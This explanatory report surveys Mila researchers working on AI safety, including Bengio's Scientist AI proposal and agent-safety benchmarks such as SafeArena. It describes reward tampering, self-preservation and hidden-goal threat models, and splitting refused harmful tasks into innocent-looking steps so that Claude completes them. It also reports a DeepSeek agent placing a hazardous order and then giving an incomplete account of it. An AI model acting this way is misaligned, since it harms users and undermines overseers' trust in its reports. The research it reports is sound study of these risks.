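# Mila faculty working on AI safety, alignment, interpretability and governance

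## Mila and its members who work on AI safety and governance

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a nonprofit research institute in Montreal that specialises in deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's chatbots and image generators. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, founded it. Much of its research aims to make AI more capable or more useful, in translation, vision, health or climate science, but about twenty of its professors spend some or most of their time studying whether AI systems are safe, honest, fair and governable. These professors come from several universities and disciplines and disagree about how dangerous AI is.

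The institute grew out of a laboratory that Bengio set up in 1993. By Mila's own account, it took its present shape in 2017, when the Université de Montréal and McGill University joined forces, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal as close partners. Professors from Université Laval, the Université de Sherbrooke, the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS) and Concordia University are also members. Mila became a nonprofit in 2018. It is one of three national institutes under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) leads. The other two are the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

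Published headcounts for Mila differ. Its undated general description of itself gives over 1,400 people, while a September 2025 press release gives over 1,500 researchers. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* is more useful because it counts faculty and students separately. It lists 197 faculty members, 42 of them new that year, and 1,222 student researchers as of October 2025. Those numbers are now a year old. Professors who work on safety, fairness or governance make up about a tenth of the 197 faculty members.

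### Membership and leadership

Professors at Mila are employed by a university and hold Mila membership as an additional affiliation. The main category is core academic member, and the second is associate academic member. Mila's *Directory* shows the category above each professor's name and university post, and the institute's website presents the core members separately as its "core expertise". A third category, core industry member, is for people who work mainly at a company. Mila announced Pascal Vincent's move from core academic to core industry member some years ago, in the same notice that named five new associate members.

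Whether a researcher is a core or associate member of Mila is a poor guide to their standing. Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are research chairs with five years of dedicated federal funding, go to both kinds of member. CIFAR's *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) describes these chairs as the bedrock of the country's AI talent. In one recent round, McGill had two new chairholders, the core member AJung Moon and the associate member David Meger.

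Bengio was Mila's scientific director until 28 March 2025, when Mila (2025) announced that he would move to a new post, founder and scientific advisor, which would leave him more time for research on AI safety and for international governance work. He remained a core academic member, kept his seat on the Scientific Council and continued to supervise dozens of graduate students, so he mostly gave up administrative work. Laurent Charlin, a professor at HEC Montréal, served as interim scientific director over the summer. Hugo Larochelle took over on 2 September 2025. Mila (2025) described him as a former head of Google's AI research lab in Montreal who had trained under Bengio. By then Bengio was also scientific director of LawZero, the nonprofit he had launched that June to build AI that is safe by design.

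Valérie Pisano has led Mila since 2018, and its news pages still listed her as president and CEO in October 2026.

### Seven terms

The work of these professors relies on a small vocabulary.

- A *language model* is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict, and so to write, more text.
- An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions to reach a goal, for instance by operating a web browser, as opposed to one that only answers questions.
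- *Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act towards the ends their developers and users intend; misalignment is the failure to do so.
- *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces the output it does.
- *Fairness* research asks whether a system treats some people or groups worse than others without good reason, and how to measure and correct that.
- *AI governance* covers the laws, standards and institutions through which societies control how companies and governments build and use AI.
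- *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### What the institute itself does

As an organisation, Mila teaches, publishes and builds tools, but it has no regulatory power. Its best-known course in this area is TRAIL (Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning), which trains research staff and people in industry. According to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, Moon played a key role in shaping it. Mila also offers a summer school on responsible AI and human rights and a course called AI Policy Compass. It runs an AI policy fellowship and publishes its fellows' work.

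Mila's direct work on safety is recent and mostly concerns children. In October 2025 it launched an AI Safety Studio, whose first project develops safeguards that detect and block harmful AI-generated content before it reaches young people. A hackathon on the same theme drew hundreds of participants in March 2026. Mila then partnered with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which releases open-source safety software so that small companies can use the same filters as large ones. This work addresses a very different risk from the loss of human control that worries Bengio. An institute can reasonably work on both, and "AI safety" in a Mila announcement could refer to either.

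The largest of these commitments is to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, modify and generally use for free. Mila (2026) announced a first partnership with Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, on 26 March 2026. The first project included private memory for AI agents, meaning ways for an agent to remember a user without exposing the user's data. On 17 September, Mila and Mozilla announced another initiative and new investment to build what they call trustworthy open-source AI.

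The federal government backed the plan the same day. BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026) reported that Mila is now responsible for the open-source part of the national AI strategy, AI for All, which Ottawa had released in June. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, would not give a figure more precise than "in the tens of millions", and Pisano confirmed that talks were continuing. Quebec had already put in $36 million in February to sustain Mila's research. Mila had publicly welcomed the federal strategy when it came out, and now stands to receive money for carrying out part of it. This is a reason to distinguish the institute's statements from those of individual professors, who can speak more bluntly, but it does not discredit Mila's policy advice.

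### The people

The table lists twenty members whose research or public argument bears on safety, fairness or governance.

| Name | University | Membership | Subject | Posts and recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Montréal | Core | AI without goals of its own; catastrophic risk | Founder and scientific advisor, Mila; scientific director, LawZero |
| David Krueger | Montréal | Core | Alignment failures; extinction risk | On leave for 2026; heads the nonprofit Evitable |
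| Aaron Courville | Montréal | Core | Deep learning; several agents learning together | Professor |
| Adam Oberman | McGill | Unconfirmed | Mathematics of machine learning and safety | Professor |
| Siva Reddy | McGill | Core | Language models; attacks on web agents | Professor |
| Sarath Chandar | Polytechnique | Core | Whether models explain themselves truthfully | Professor |
| Gauthier Gidel | Montréal | Core | Adversarial robustness; bias | CIFAR chair renewed October 2025 |
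| Irina Rish | Montréal | Core | Large-scale and continual learning | Professor |
| Golnoosh Farnadi | McGill | Core | Algorithmic fairness | Former co-director of a McGill AI and society programme |
| Ulrich Aïvodji | ÉTS | Unconfirmed | Fairness, privacy, misleading explanations | Professor |
| Foutse Khomh | Polytechnique | Joined as associate | Reliable software built on machine learning | Named Polytechnique's research director, December 2025 |
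| AJung Moon | McGill | Core | Robot ethics; safety evaluation | New CIFAR chair, 2026 |
| Catherine Régis | Montréal | Joined as associate | Law and AI governance | CIFAR chair; named co-chair at the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| Jean-François Godbout | Montréal | Unconfirmed | Political science; AI and misinformation | Professor |
| Reihaneh Rabbany | McGill | Core | Networks and online harm | Professor |
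| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal | Core | Interpretability; responsible AI | Professor |
| Blake Richards | McGill | Core | Neuroscience and AI | Also at Google |
| Dhanya Sridhar | Montréal | Core | Cause and effect in machine learning | Professor |
| Guillaume Lajoie | Montréal | Core | Neural computation in brains and machines | Professor |
| Joelle Pineau | McGill | Core | Reinforcement learning; reproducible research | Left Meta, joined Cohere, 2025 |

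Apart from those of Bengio, Krueger and Moon, the core labels date from 2025 or earlier and may have changed.

David Krueger did his graduate work in Montreal with Bengio and Courville, who are now his colleagues (Mila, *David Scott Krueger*). He returned as an assistant professor in 2024 after three years at Cambridge, and CIFAR named him one of its new chairs in October 2025. He has also moved further from laboratory research than the other members. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) lists him as chief executive of Evitable, which he founded in 2025 to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and is not accepting new students.

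Pineau led Meta's fundamental AI research group for years while keeping her McGill professorship. She left Meta in 2025 and that August became chief AI officer at Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere is also a partner of Mila, whose *Canada's National AI Strategy* mentions joint work on Quebec French and on testing models in several languages. Richards has a post at Google. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar are on the list partly as sceptics, since they have argued publicly that a focus on extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

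Others have taken administrative or public roles. Khomh was scientific co-director of IVADO, a Montreal-based university AI consortium, until his appointment at Polytechnique, which IVADO announced in *Foutse Khomh appointed Director of Research and Innovation at Polytechnique Montréal* (2025). Régis, the lawyer in the group, joined Mila as an associate member in the same intake as Khomh. Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report* lists her appointment at the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the year's distinctions. The appointment puts her closer to federal policy than most of the computer scientists. Farnadi helped found the McGill Collaborative for AI and Society and led its work to add ethics to the university's computer science classes. McGill University's *Elsa Vasseur appointed McCAIS Co-Director* marked the end of her term in October 2026.

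### R10, the shared research programme

R10, IVADO's research group on AI safety and alignment, is the clearest sign of joint work. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* argues that companies release language models much faster than anyone studies their safety, and it sets out a multi-year programme with three axes.

The first axis deals with harms from present systems. Gidel and Courville share a project on bias, because language models can amplify prejudices in their training data. They also work with Reddy and with Christopher Pal of Polytechnique on the weak points of web agents, since an attacker, possibly another AI agent, can hijack them. Courville and Pal have a further project on making autonomous agents robust, because agents in the physical world can behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

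Interpretability is the second axis, and R10 takes two approaches to it. Chandar, Khomh and Pal try to make existing models' explanations of their own answers more faithful, meaning closer to what actually determined the answers. Bengio, Sridhar and Christian Gagné of Université Laval work on symbolic models, which express what they have learned in rules or formulas that people can read, and so need less explanation afterward. The second approach avoids the problem of models producing plausible but false explanations, but readable models have historically done worse on messy material such as ordinary language.

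The third axis concerns what happens when many agents interact. Courville and Sridhar, with Audrey Durand of Université Laval, aim to develop new tests of how language-model agents behave in groups and algorithms for learning in such settings, and to use causal models to reward behaviour that benefits everyone. This work has its own axis because an agent can pass every test alone and still cause harm when it interacts with others.

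Bengio and Siamak Ravanbakhsh of McGill also share a project on efficient posterior inference, which means using little computation to work out how probable each of many possible explanations is, given the evidence. Bengio's proposal for a safe AI depends on this kind of inference.

Seven of the twelve projects are therefore shared, and the other five each list one researcher. Krueger's project attempts to replicate findings of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. Rabbany works on reasoning with graphs and Maharaj on tools for interpretability. Pascal Germain of Laval seeks statistical guarantees for language models' reasoning, and Nora Boulahia-Cuppens of Polytechnique works on visual tools for explaining neural networks. R10 is thus partly a collaboration and partly a grouping of separate projects. Courville, with four projects, does the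 most to connect its projects. Pal, with three, has also helped run IVADO since March 2026, when IVADO's *Christopher Pal Appointed Interim Co-Scientific Director* (2026) announced his new post.

Ten of the twenty people in the table have a project in R10. Régis, Godbout, Moon, Farnadi and Aïvodji do not, so the group lacks the table's lawyer, its political scientist and most of its researchers on ethics and fairness. R10's members expect to play a key role in advising the government on AI safety, but those currently listed are computer scientists and engineers.

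## Theoretical work: Bengio's proposal for an AI without goals

Most Mila researchers who work on safety study the kinds of AI that companies already sell, and try to find or fix faults in them. Bengio wants to build a different kind, called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. His nonprofit, LawZero, exists to build it. The main arguments for the design are in two papers, a diagnosis from February 2025 and a mathematical safety argument from July 2026. Adam Oberman of McGill co-authored both.

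### Where unwanted goals come from

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the leading companies are combining superhuman abilities with agency, and that the two are much more dangerous together than apart. They trace AI systems' unwanted goals to ordinary training methods. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people who want to survive and get their way, and who sometimes lie to do so. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the score measures human approval, both correct answers and flattery can raise it.

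A developer can specify a goal that contains a loophole. A system can also learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and testing but diverges from it afterwards. In the extreme case, called reward tampering, the system takes control of the mechanism that scores it. If a system can do this, its optimal strategy for maximising reward is to combine tampering with self-preservation. Almost any goal, however harmless, gives a capable agent some reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal.

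Bengio and his co-authors rely on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown. They do not claim to know how likely a catastrophe is. The principle is a fair reason to look for an alternative to agents, but it is not evidence that their proposal would work.

### From text to probabilities

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues tried to supply that evidence in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which sets out a formal argument about one component, the Predictor. The argument begins with the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue true and false sentences alike. The Scientist AI's pipeline would rewrite nearly every source as a record that somebody claimed something, with the author, venue and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth accelerates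 constantly upward would become a true record that the Society stated this in 2025. Plain factual form would be reserved for direct measurements, the output of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. This would make "Is X true?" a different query from "What would people say about X?"

From these records, training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior:

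Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

Dₙ is the dataset, a fixed list of n observations. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned to possible accounts of the world before seeing any data, and it favours shorter accounts. The vertical bar means "given", and the dot stands for whatever statement someone asks about. Pₙ is the posterior, the prior updated to account for the data.

The system treats a claim as evidence without assuming it is true. For example, suppose the prior probability that a compound is toxic is 10%, and that a source would call it toxic 80% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it were not. After the source calls it toxic, the posterior probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

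Nobody can compute the posterior exactly over all the statements that language can express, so the Predictor, Q, approximates it with a neural network. Q(y | x) estimates the probability that y is true given x. The training objective reaches zero only when Q agrees with Pₙ on every query. Bengio and colleagues call such a system honest in a narrow sense. Its answers can be wrong, but they depend on the prior, the data and the model, never on any preference about what they will cause.

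A second learned model, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that might be relevant to a query, and Q estimates how probable each one is. When a record reads "A wrote X", the Explainer must include "X is true" among the candidate explanations. Q must therefore estimate the probability of X itself, even in fields where the data contain few direct measurements. At run time the system can average over several sets of hypotheses, which takes longer but can improve the answer and leaves a trace that people can inspect.

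### Keeping consequences out of training

The central requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause in the world. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also excludes choosing among saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate each proved after release, because a Predictor can score well on that measure by making the world easier to predict. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers may add those effects, once observed, to a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

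The formal definition uses shuffles of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by such a shuffle. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time and can be influenced by published forecasts. Swapping up and down is a permitted shuffle. If an invariant Predictor pulls the number towards +5 from one side, it must pull equally hard towards −5 from the other, so it cannot drive the number to +5 from every starting point. It can still drive the number to zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. How much steering the condition removes therefore depends on how many such symmetries the prior has, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this. They also concede that the condition is hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

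The informal rule may be the harder one to follow in practice. An organisation that keeps developing the versions its users like best is still selecting for consequences, though more slowly.

### Actions and the guardrail

The Predictor only answers queries. Separate code called the scaffold, which people can read and audit, takes any action, such as running a search, using a tool or releasing an answer. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold gets the Predictor's estimates of the probability of a specified harm H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If release would raise the log-odds by α or more, the guardrail withholds the answer.

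If α were 0.5, for example, the guardrail would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by about 0.70. It would allow an answer that raises the probability from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41, even though the absolute increase in risk is ten times as large. A log-odds rule is therefore stricter when harm is unlikely than when it is already likely. It also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that settings where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

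People have to define H. The authors concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that theirs need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system.

### What the theorem bounds

Even with an honest target, training could produce a dangerous Predictor, because real training is random and stops short of the target. A Predictor counts as dangerous here if, even behind the guardrail, its answers taken together raise the log-odds of H under the posterior Pₙ by more than a set limit, compared with a system that always withholds its answers.

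Under Theorem 5.26, the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at any given step is at most C × R. To define R, randomly initialised, untrained Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their distance from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band.

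The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the result's value depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. It assumes only that C is finite and that training never reaches Predictors that were impossible at the start. If R were one in a million and C were a million, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm needs many errors in the right places and the same direction, and that C is modest because nothing in training pushes the Predictor towards harm. Their wider safety case also needs the ideal posterior to be safe behind its own guardrail, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. For readers who reject the assumption about C, they offer a weaker result. With enough computation, the Predictor converges on the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is, but this result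 guarantees nothing at any stage before the limit.

An illustrative calculation shows why R might be small and what could go wrong. Suppose a harm requires the Predictor to underestimate risk on 20 separate occasions, each with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the joint probability is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But one network produces all 20 answers, so a single flaw can affect all of them. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand has a flaw that makes each underestimate 90% likely. The joint probability is then about 0.001 × 0.9²⁰, or roughly one in 8,000. The probability of each individual error is still about 0.1, so testing the questions one at a time would barely reveal the difference. If the errors always occur together, the joint probability is 0.1.

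Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot with 10,000 critical judgements and a 1% chance of error on each. If the errors were independent, the probability of getting every judgement wrong would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the error rate is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also concede in an appendix that such failures can be far less rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which a Predictor can change a great deal without much worsening its training score. Counting combinations cannot show whether they do, because that depends on the trained networks.

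### Objections and replies

The first step in the pipeline, recording claims, is the least developed. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it. Real text includes quotations inside quotations, irony, and textbooks that mix measurement with opinion. To handle this, they propose treating almost everything as a claim by default, flagging suspicious records, and having the system abstain when the meaning is unclear. They also assume that facts will come to dominate the system's explanations, because one fact can explain what many independent sources say. But a widely repeated myth can also explain why sources agree. Their answer is that a myth fits badly with the rest of the evidence, which is plausible for the shape of the Earth but less so for subjects where the evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues classify these assumptions as premises to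 test.

A deeper worry is that training might produce a network that pursues a goal nobody rewarded, a possibility that Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a network would still have to make coordinated errors, which are rare at every level of accuracy. By itself, rarity among untrained networks is weak reassurance, because accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among them, yet training is meant to find them. The argument therefore depends on the claim that training has a signal for accuracy but none for danger. The central question is whether learning to model scheming agents very well also builds machinery that could steer outcomes, and the theorem assumes that it does not.

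In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem, which is that a model's stated answers may not reflect what it internally represents as true. The Scientist AI partly addresses this because the Explainer puts its reasoning into sentences and the Predictor must score each one consistently. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs the system never puts into words could stay hidden.

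The proposal's answer to the objection that a system without goals would lose out commercially is that scaffolding built on top of the Predictor can act while the Predictor stays honest, and that any learned part that selects tools should count as successful only when it improves prediction. But the theorem does not cover the resulting agent. It does not cover adversarial queries either, which matters for monitoring the most advanced AI systems, the use LawZero promotes most. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Iulian Serban, its senior director of research and development, calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for this task. An agent trained by reward may search for actions that its monitor fails to catch, and it could find gaps in the definition of harm, or in the Predictor's estimates, that random error would seldom hit. The theorem is much stronger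 as an argument about the Predictor's own motives than about its effectiveness as a monitor.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their data format adds information and removes none, so in principle a model with the same architecture, data and computation would retain what an ordinary language model learns. They have not verified this empirically. Developers would have to train the model from scratch, because the design rules out starting from an existing language model. Averaging over hypotheses also adds computation to each answer.

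The July paper contains no reply to the objection that the proposed AI may arrive too late. By February 2025, Bengio and his co-authors were already describing general-purpose agents as the leading companies' main focus. Using the proposed AI as a guardrail helps somewhat, since companies could adopt it without giving up their agents. A version made by retraining an existing language model would presumably be ready sooner, but the safety guarantees would not cover it.

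### Exclusions and proposed experiments

The argument addresses a single danger, a Predictor that develops hidden aims. It does not cover human misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, hazards that the data do not reveal, rigged datasets, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's announcement describes the work as a formal case resting on assumptions, but its conclusion that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" is stronger than those assumptions allow.

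Bengio and colleagues propose several tests:

- Put the same claim to the system as a fact and as something a person said, then vary it by paraphrase, translation and contradiction, to see whether the two forms keep their separate meanings.
- Retrain an existing language model on the new data format and objective, and compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models.
- Train many Predictors from random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding few would not prove it.
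- Check whether the information that guides training, such as gradients, predicts which Predictors are dangerous by some proxy measure. If it does, C may be large.

The last two go to the heart of the theorem, and small Predictors with an artificial harm would be enough for a start.

Validation of the data format and of the system's caution was still listed as future work in July 2026. LawZero's *Research* page reports an experiment on existing language models, in which Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues blanked out the models' internal signals at one sentence, or added noise to them, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods blank out signals in the same way, a model might in principle learn to recognise when it is in training. That is a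 reason to take hidden behaviour seriously, but the experiment preceded the July argument and did not test a Scientist AI.

### LawZero's staff and money

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025, after an incubation period at Mila, which remains its operating partner. LawZero (2025) reported a technical team of over 15 researchers and named as donors the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but gave no funding total. According to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, LawZero had raised US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by the time it announced a Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size.

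Government money followed in 2026. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) identified LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation between the two countries. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that month that LawZero could not yet say how much money it wanted from Ottawa.

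On 16 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) described the whole sum as secured, but "up to" means it is a maximum. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, also reported a maximum and gave no breakdown between the two countries. Even after conversion to US dollars, the full amount would be several times the total LawZero had previously reported raising.

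The money is for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Solomon, the federal AI minister, welcomed the investment as a way to build AI "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". LawZero said at its launch that its nonprofit status would protect it from market and government pressures, but two governments are now set to be its largest known funders. Nothing public suggests that either government has influenced the research. Pressure is most likely when LawZero has to decide whether a Predictor that its funders want to use is ready.

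## Experiments and audits on AI models

Most safety research at Mila, unlike the Scientist AI proposal, measures how existing models behave. It addresses narrower questions with firmer evidence, but that evidence becomes outdated quickly because many of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

### Whether web agents carry out harmful requests

A model that refuses to write an abusive message in a chat window may still post one when it controls a web browser. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Siva Reddy's group at McGill, tests for this with 250 harmful tasks, each paired with a safe task that needs similar steps. In one pair, the agent writes to a shop owner through a contact form, to give thanks for a discount in the safe task and to send blackmail in the harmful one. The tasks run on simulated versions of a forum, an online shop, a code-hosting platform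 and a shop's management system. There are 50 harmful tasks in each of five categories: misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. People wrote 150 of the harmful tasks and checked the other 100, which a language model drafted.

The pairs matter because an agent can fail at a harmful task through lack of skill. If it completes the safe version but not the harmful one, lack of skill is a less likely explanation.

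| Agent | Safe tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed when started partway | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.2% | 7.6% | 14.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 18.4% | 14.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8.4% | 11.2% | 22.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 24.4% | 26.0% | 33.2% | 0.7% |

The completion rates come from an automatic check and pool all 250 tasks of each kind. The refusal rates come from GPT-4o, which graded records of what each agent did. Only Claude completed far fewer harmful tasks than safe ones. Llama and Qwen completed slightly more harmful tasks than safe ones, mostly because small differences between paired tasks, such as a product's position on the page, made them fail.

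The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for GPT-4o, 34.7%, which comes from the GPT-4o judge. That percentage matches 52 out of 150 tasks but no whole number out of 250, so the judge's figures probably cover only the tasks that people wrote. On those tasks, the automatic check gives 20.7% for GPT-4o. People also graded two of the agents. They counted 22.2% of harmful tasks as completed by Qwen, compared with 24.0% by the automatic check and 27.3% by the judge. This suggests that the judge overcounts completed tasks and that the lower figure for GPT-4o is closer to the true rate.

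The benchmark's combined safety score has a similar problem. It is the share of completed safe tasks whose harmful twin the agent did not complete. Claude completed 53 safe tasks and scored 55%, which implies that it completed about 24 harmful twins, but the detailed results show only 19 harmful completions in all. The separate completion rates for safe and harmful tasks are a better guide.

Gauthier Gidel studies adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when inputs are designed to make it fail. He co-authored *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which Mila (2026) listed among its papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper concludes that language-model judges fail to measure this ability reliably, which is a more general reason for caution about automated judges. In SafeArena the judge agreed well with people, with a Cohen's kappa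 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Tur and colleagues calculated this only on cases where the two human graders agreed with each other.

According to the human grades, Qwen attempted 77% of the harmful tasks but could not finish them, so much of its apparent safety was lack of skill. Agents have become much more capable since then, and one that refused as rarely as Qwen would presumably do far more damage today. Claude refused 64% of the tasks, but in most of those cases it had already started work.

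Tur and colleagues took 49 tasks that Claude had refused and had a person give it each one as a series of innocent-looking steps. Claude completed all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts. Starting an agent partway through a harmful task also raised completion for all five models. But in a separate count, Claude's refusal rate fell only from about 58% to 54%, so much of that increase may reflect having less of the task left to do.

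These scores are now out of date. On a different test, which uses written prompts, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives GPT-4o a safety score of 0.56, where 1 means a model always refuses. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 1.00, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Tur and colleagues had named such filters as a possible defence and warned that splitting up a request might defeat them. SafeArena tested models on simulated sites where they already had every permission they needed, so it cannot show how often a commercial agent with filters and account checks would complete harmful tasks on a real site.

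It also does not cover agents that act together. Irina Rish, whose main subject is large-scale learning, co-authored a 2026 ICML position paper on this problem. The paper argues that AI agents may collude, and that this risk justifies requiring them to be certified before they make market decisions.

The harmful requests in SafeArena are all openly harmful, which makes them easier to refuse than many requests in ordinary use. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) therefore uses 300 computer tasks with harmless-looking instructions, where the danger lies in a scam email, a deceptive website or the result of the work. *SEAM* (2026) describes individual runs of this kind, including one in which a DeepSeek agent had to order an ointment for a man who smoked in bed. The ointment was half paraffin, which made it a fire hazard. The agent noted the danger at its second step but placed the order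 anyway. Its final message began "I've stopped short of confirming this to Sam", which was true of its reply to Sam but left out the fact that it had placed the order.

### Whether models explain their answers truthfully

A model's explanation of why it gave an answer is hard to check, because nobody can simply read the reason off the network. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) instead tested whether the explanation correctly predicts the model's later answers. Andreas Madsen was then a doctoral student in the Chandar Lab at Polytechnique Montréal.

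Suppose a model rejects a candidate for a software job. The researcher asks the model to edit the résumé as little as possible so that it would accept the candidate, and the model changes a biology degree to one in computer science. The researcher then submits the edited résumé in a new session, because the earlier request might otherwise influence the model's decision. If the model now accepts the candidate, the explanation passes.

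Madsen and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation:

- A *counterfactual* changes the text so that the model should give the opposite answer.
- A *feature attribution* lists the important words. The researchers blank out those words, and the model should then be unable to answer.
- A *redaction* is similar, except that the model blanks out the words itself.

The researchers used five open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four public datasets. The largest dataset had 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and the smallest had 277 pairs of texts where the model had to decide whether one followed from the other. The other two had questions about short passages. The model could answer "unknown". The researchers kept only the cases it had first classified correctly.

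Whether an explanation was faithful depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 70B gave consistently faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, while its lists of important words were faithful only for the text pairs and one set of questions. For film reviews, the most faithful kind was counterfactual for Llama 2, feature attribution for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Rewording the prompts made little difference to Llama 2 70B's results, so their wording probably does not explain its failures. Users have no practical way to know whether their combination of model, task and explanation gives faithful results, and Madsen and colleagues reasonably conclude that people should not trust such explanations in general.

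Madsen and colleagues regard a pass as more informative than a failure, because a model that fails might have given a better explanation with another prompt. But a pass can also be nearly uninformative. In one of their examples, they gave Llama 2 a scathing review of a film about Ned Kelly and asked it to make the review positive with as few edits as possible. It wrote an almost entirely new review full of praise. The new session classified that review as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, though it shows very little about which words had made the original negative. A model could also pass by imitating how people judge texts, without any access to its own workings. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, whom Madsen and colleagues cite, have argued that work of this kind measures consistency rather than faithfulness.

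Madsen and colleagues left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of the study because the developers kept updating the models, which would have made the results impossible to reproduce. The researchers also feared that the licence terms could make them liable for damages if they published unflattering results. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about the most widely used models of its time or those of 2026.

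*NeuroFaith* (2025), a later test that Chandar developed with Milan Bhan and others, extracts the concepts that an explanation mentions and uses interpretability methods to measure whether each one affected the answer. It could catch an explanation that sounds right and is consistent but has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Unlike the earlier check, it also handles free-form explanations. But it needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed commercial model, and its results are only as reliable as the interpretability method it uses.

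### Fairwashing

Ulrich Aïvodji of ÉTS studies fairwashing, which means presenting a misleading explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. A company may have reason to do this when it faces an audit.

The setting is usually a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and is too complex for people to read. To explain it, the company supplies a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that mostly reaches the same decisions. The share of cases on which the two agree is the explanation's fidelity. Aïvodji and his co-authors measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap:

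|P(ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

Here ŷ = 1 means the decision is favourable, and A is the person's group. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 0.20.

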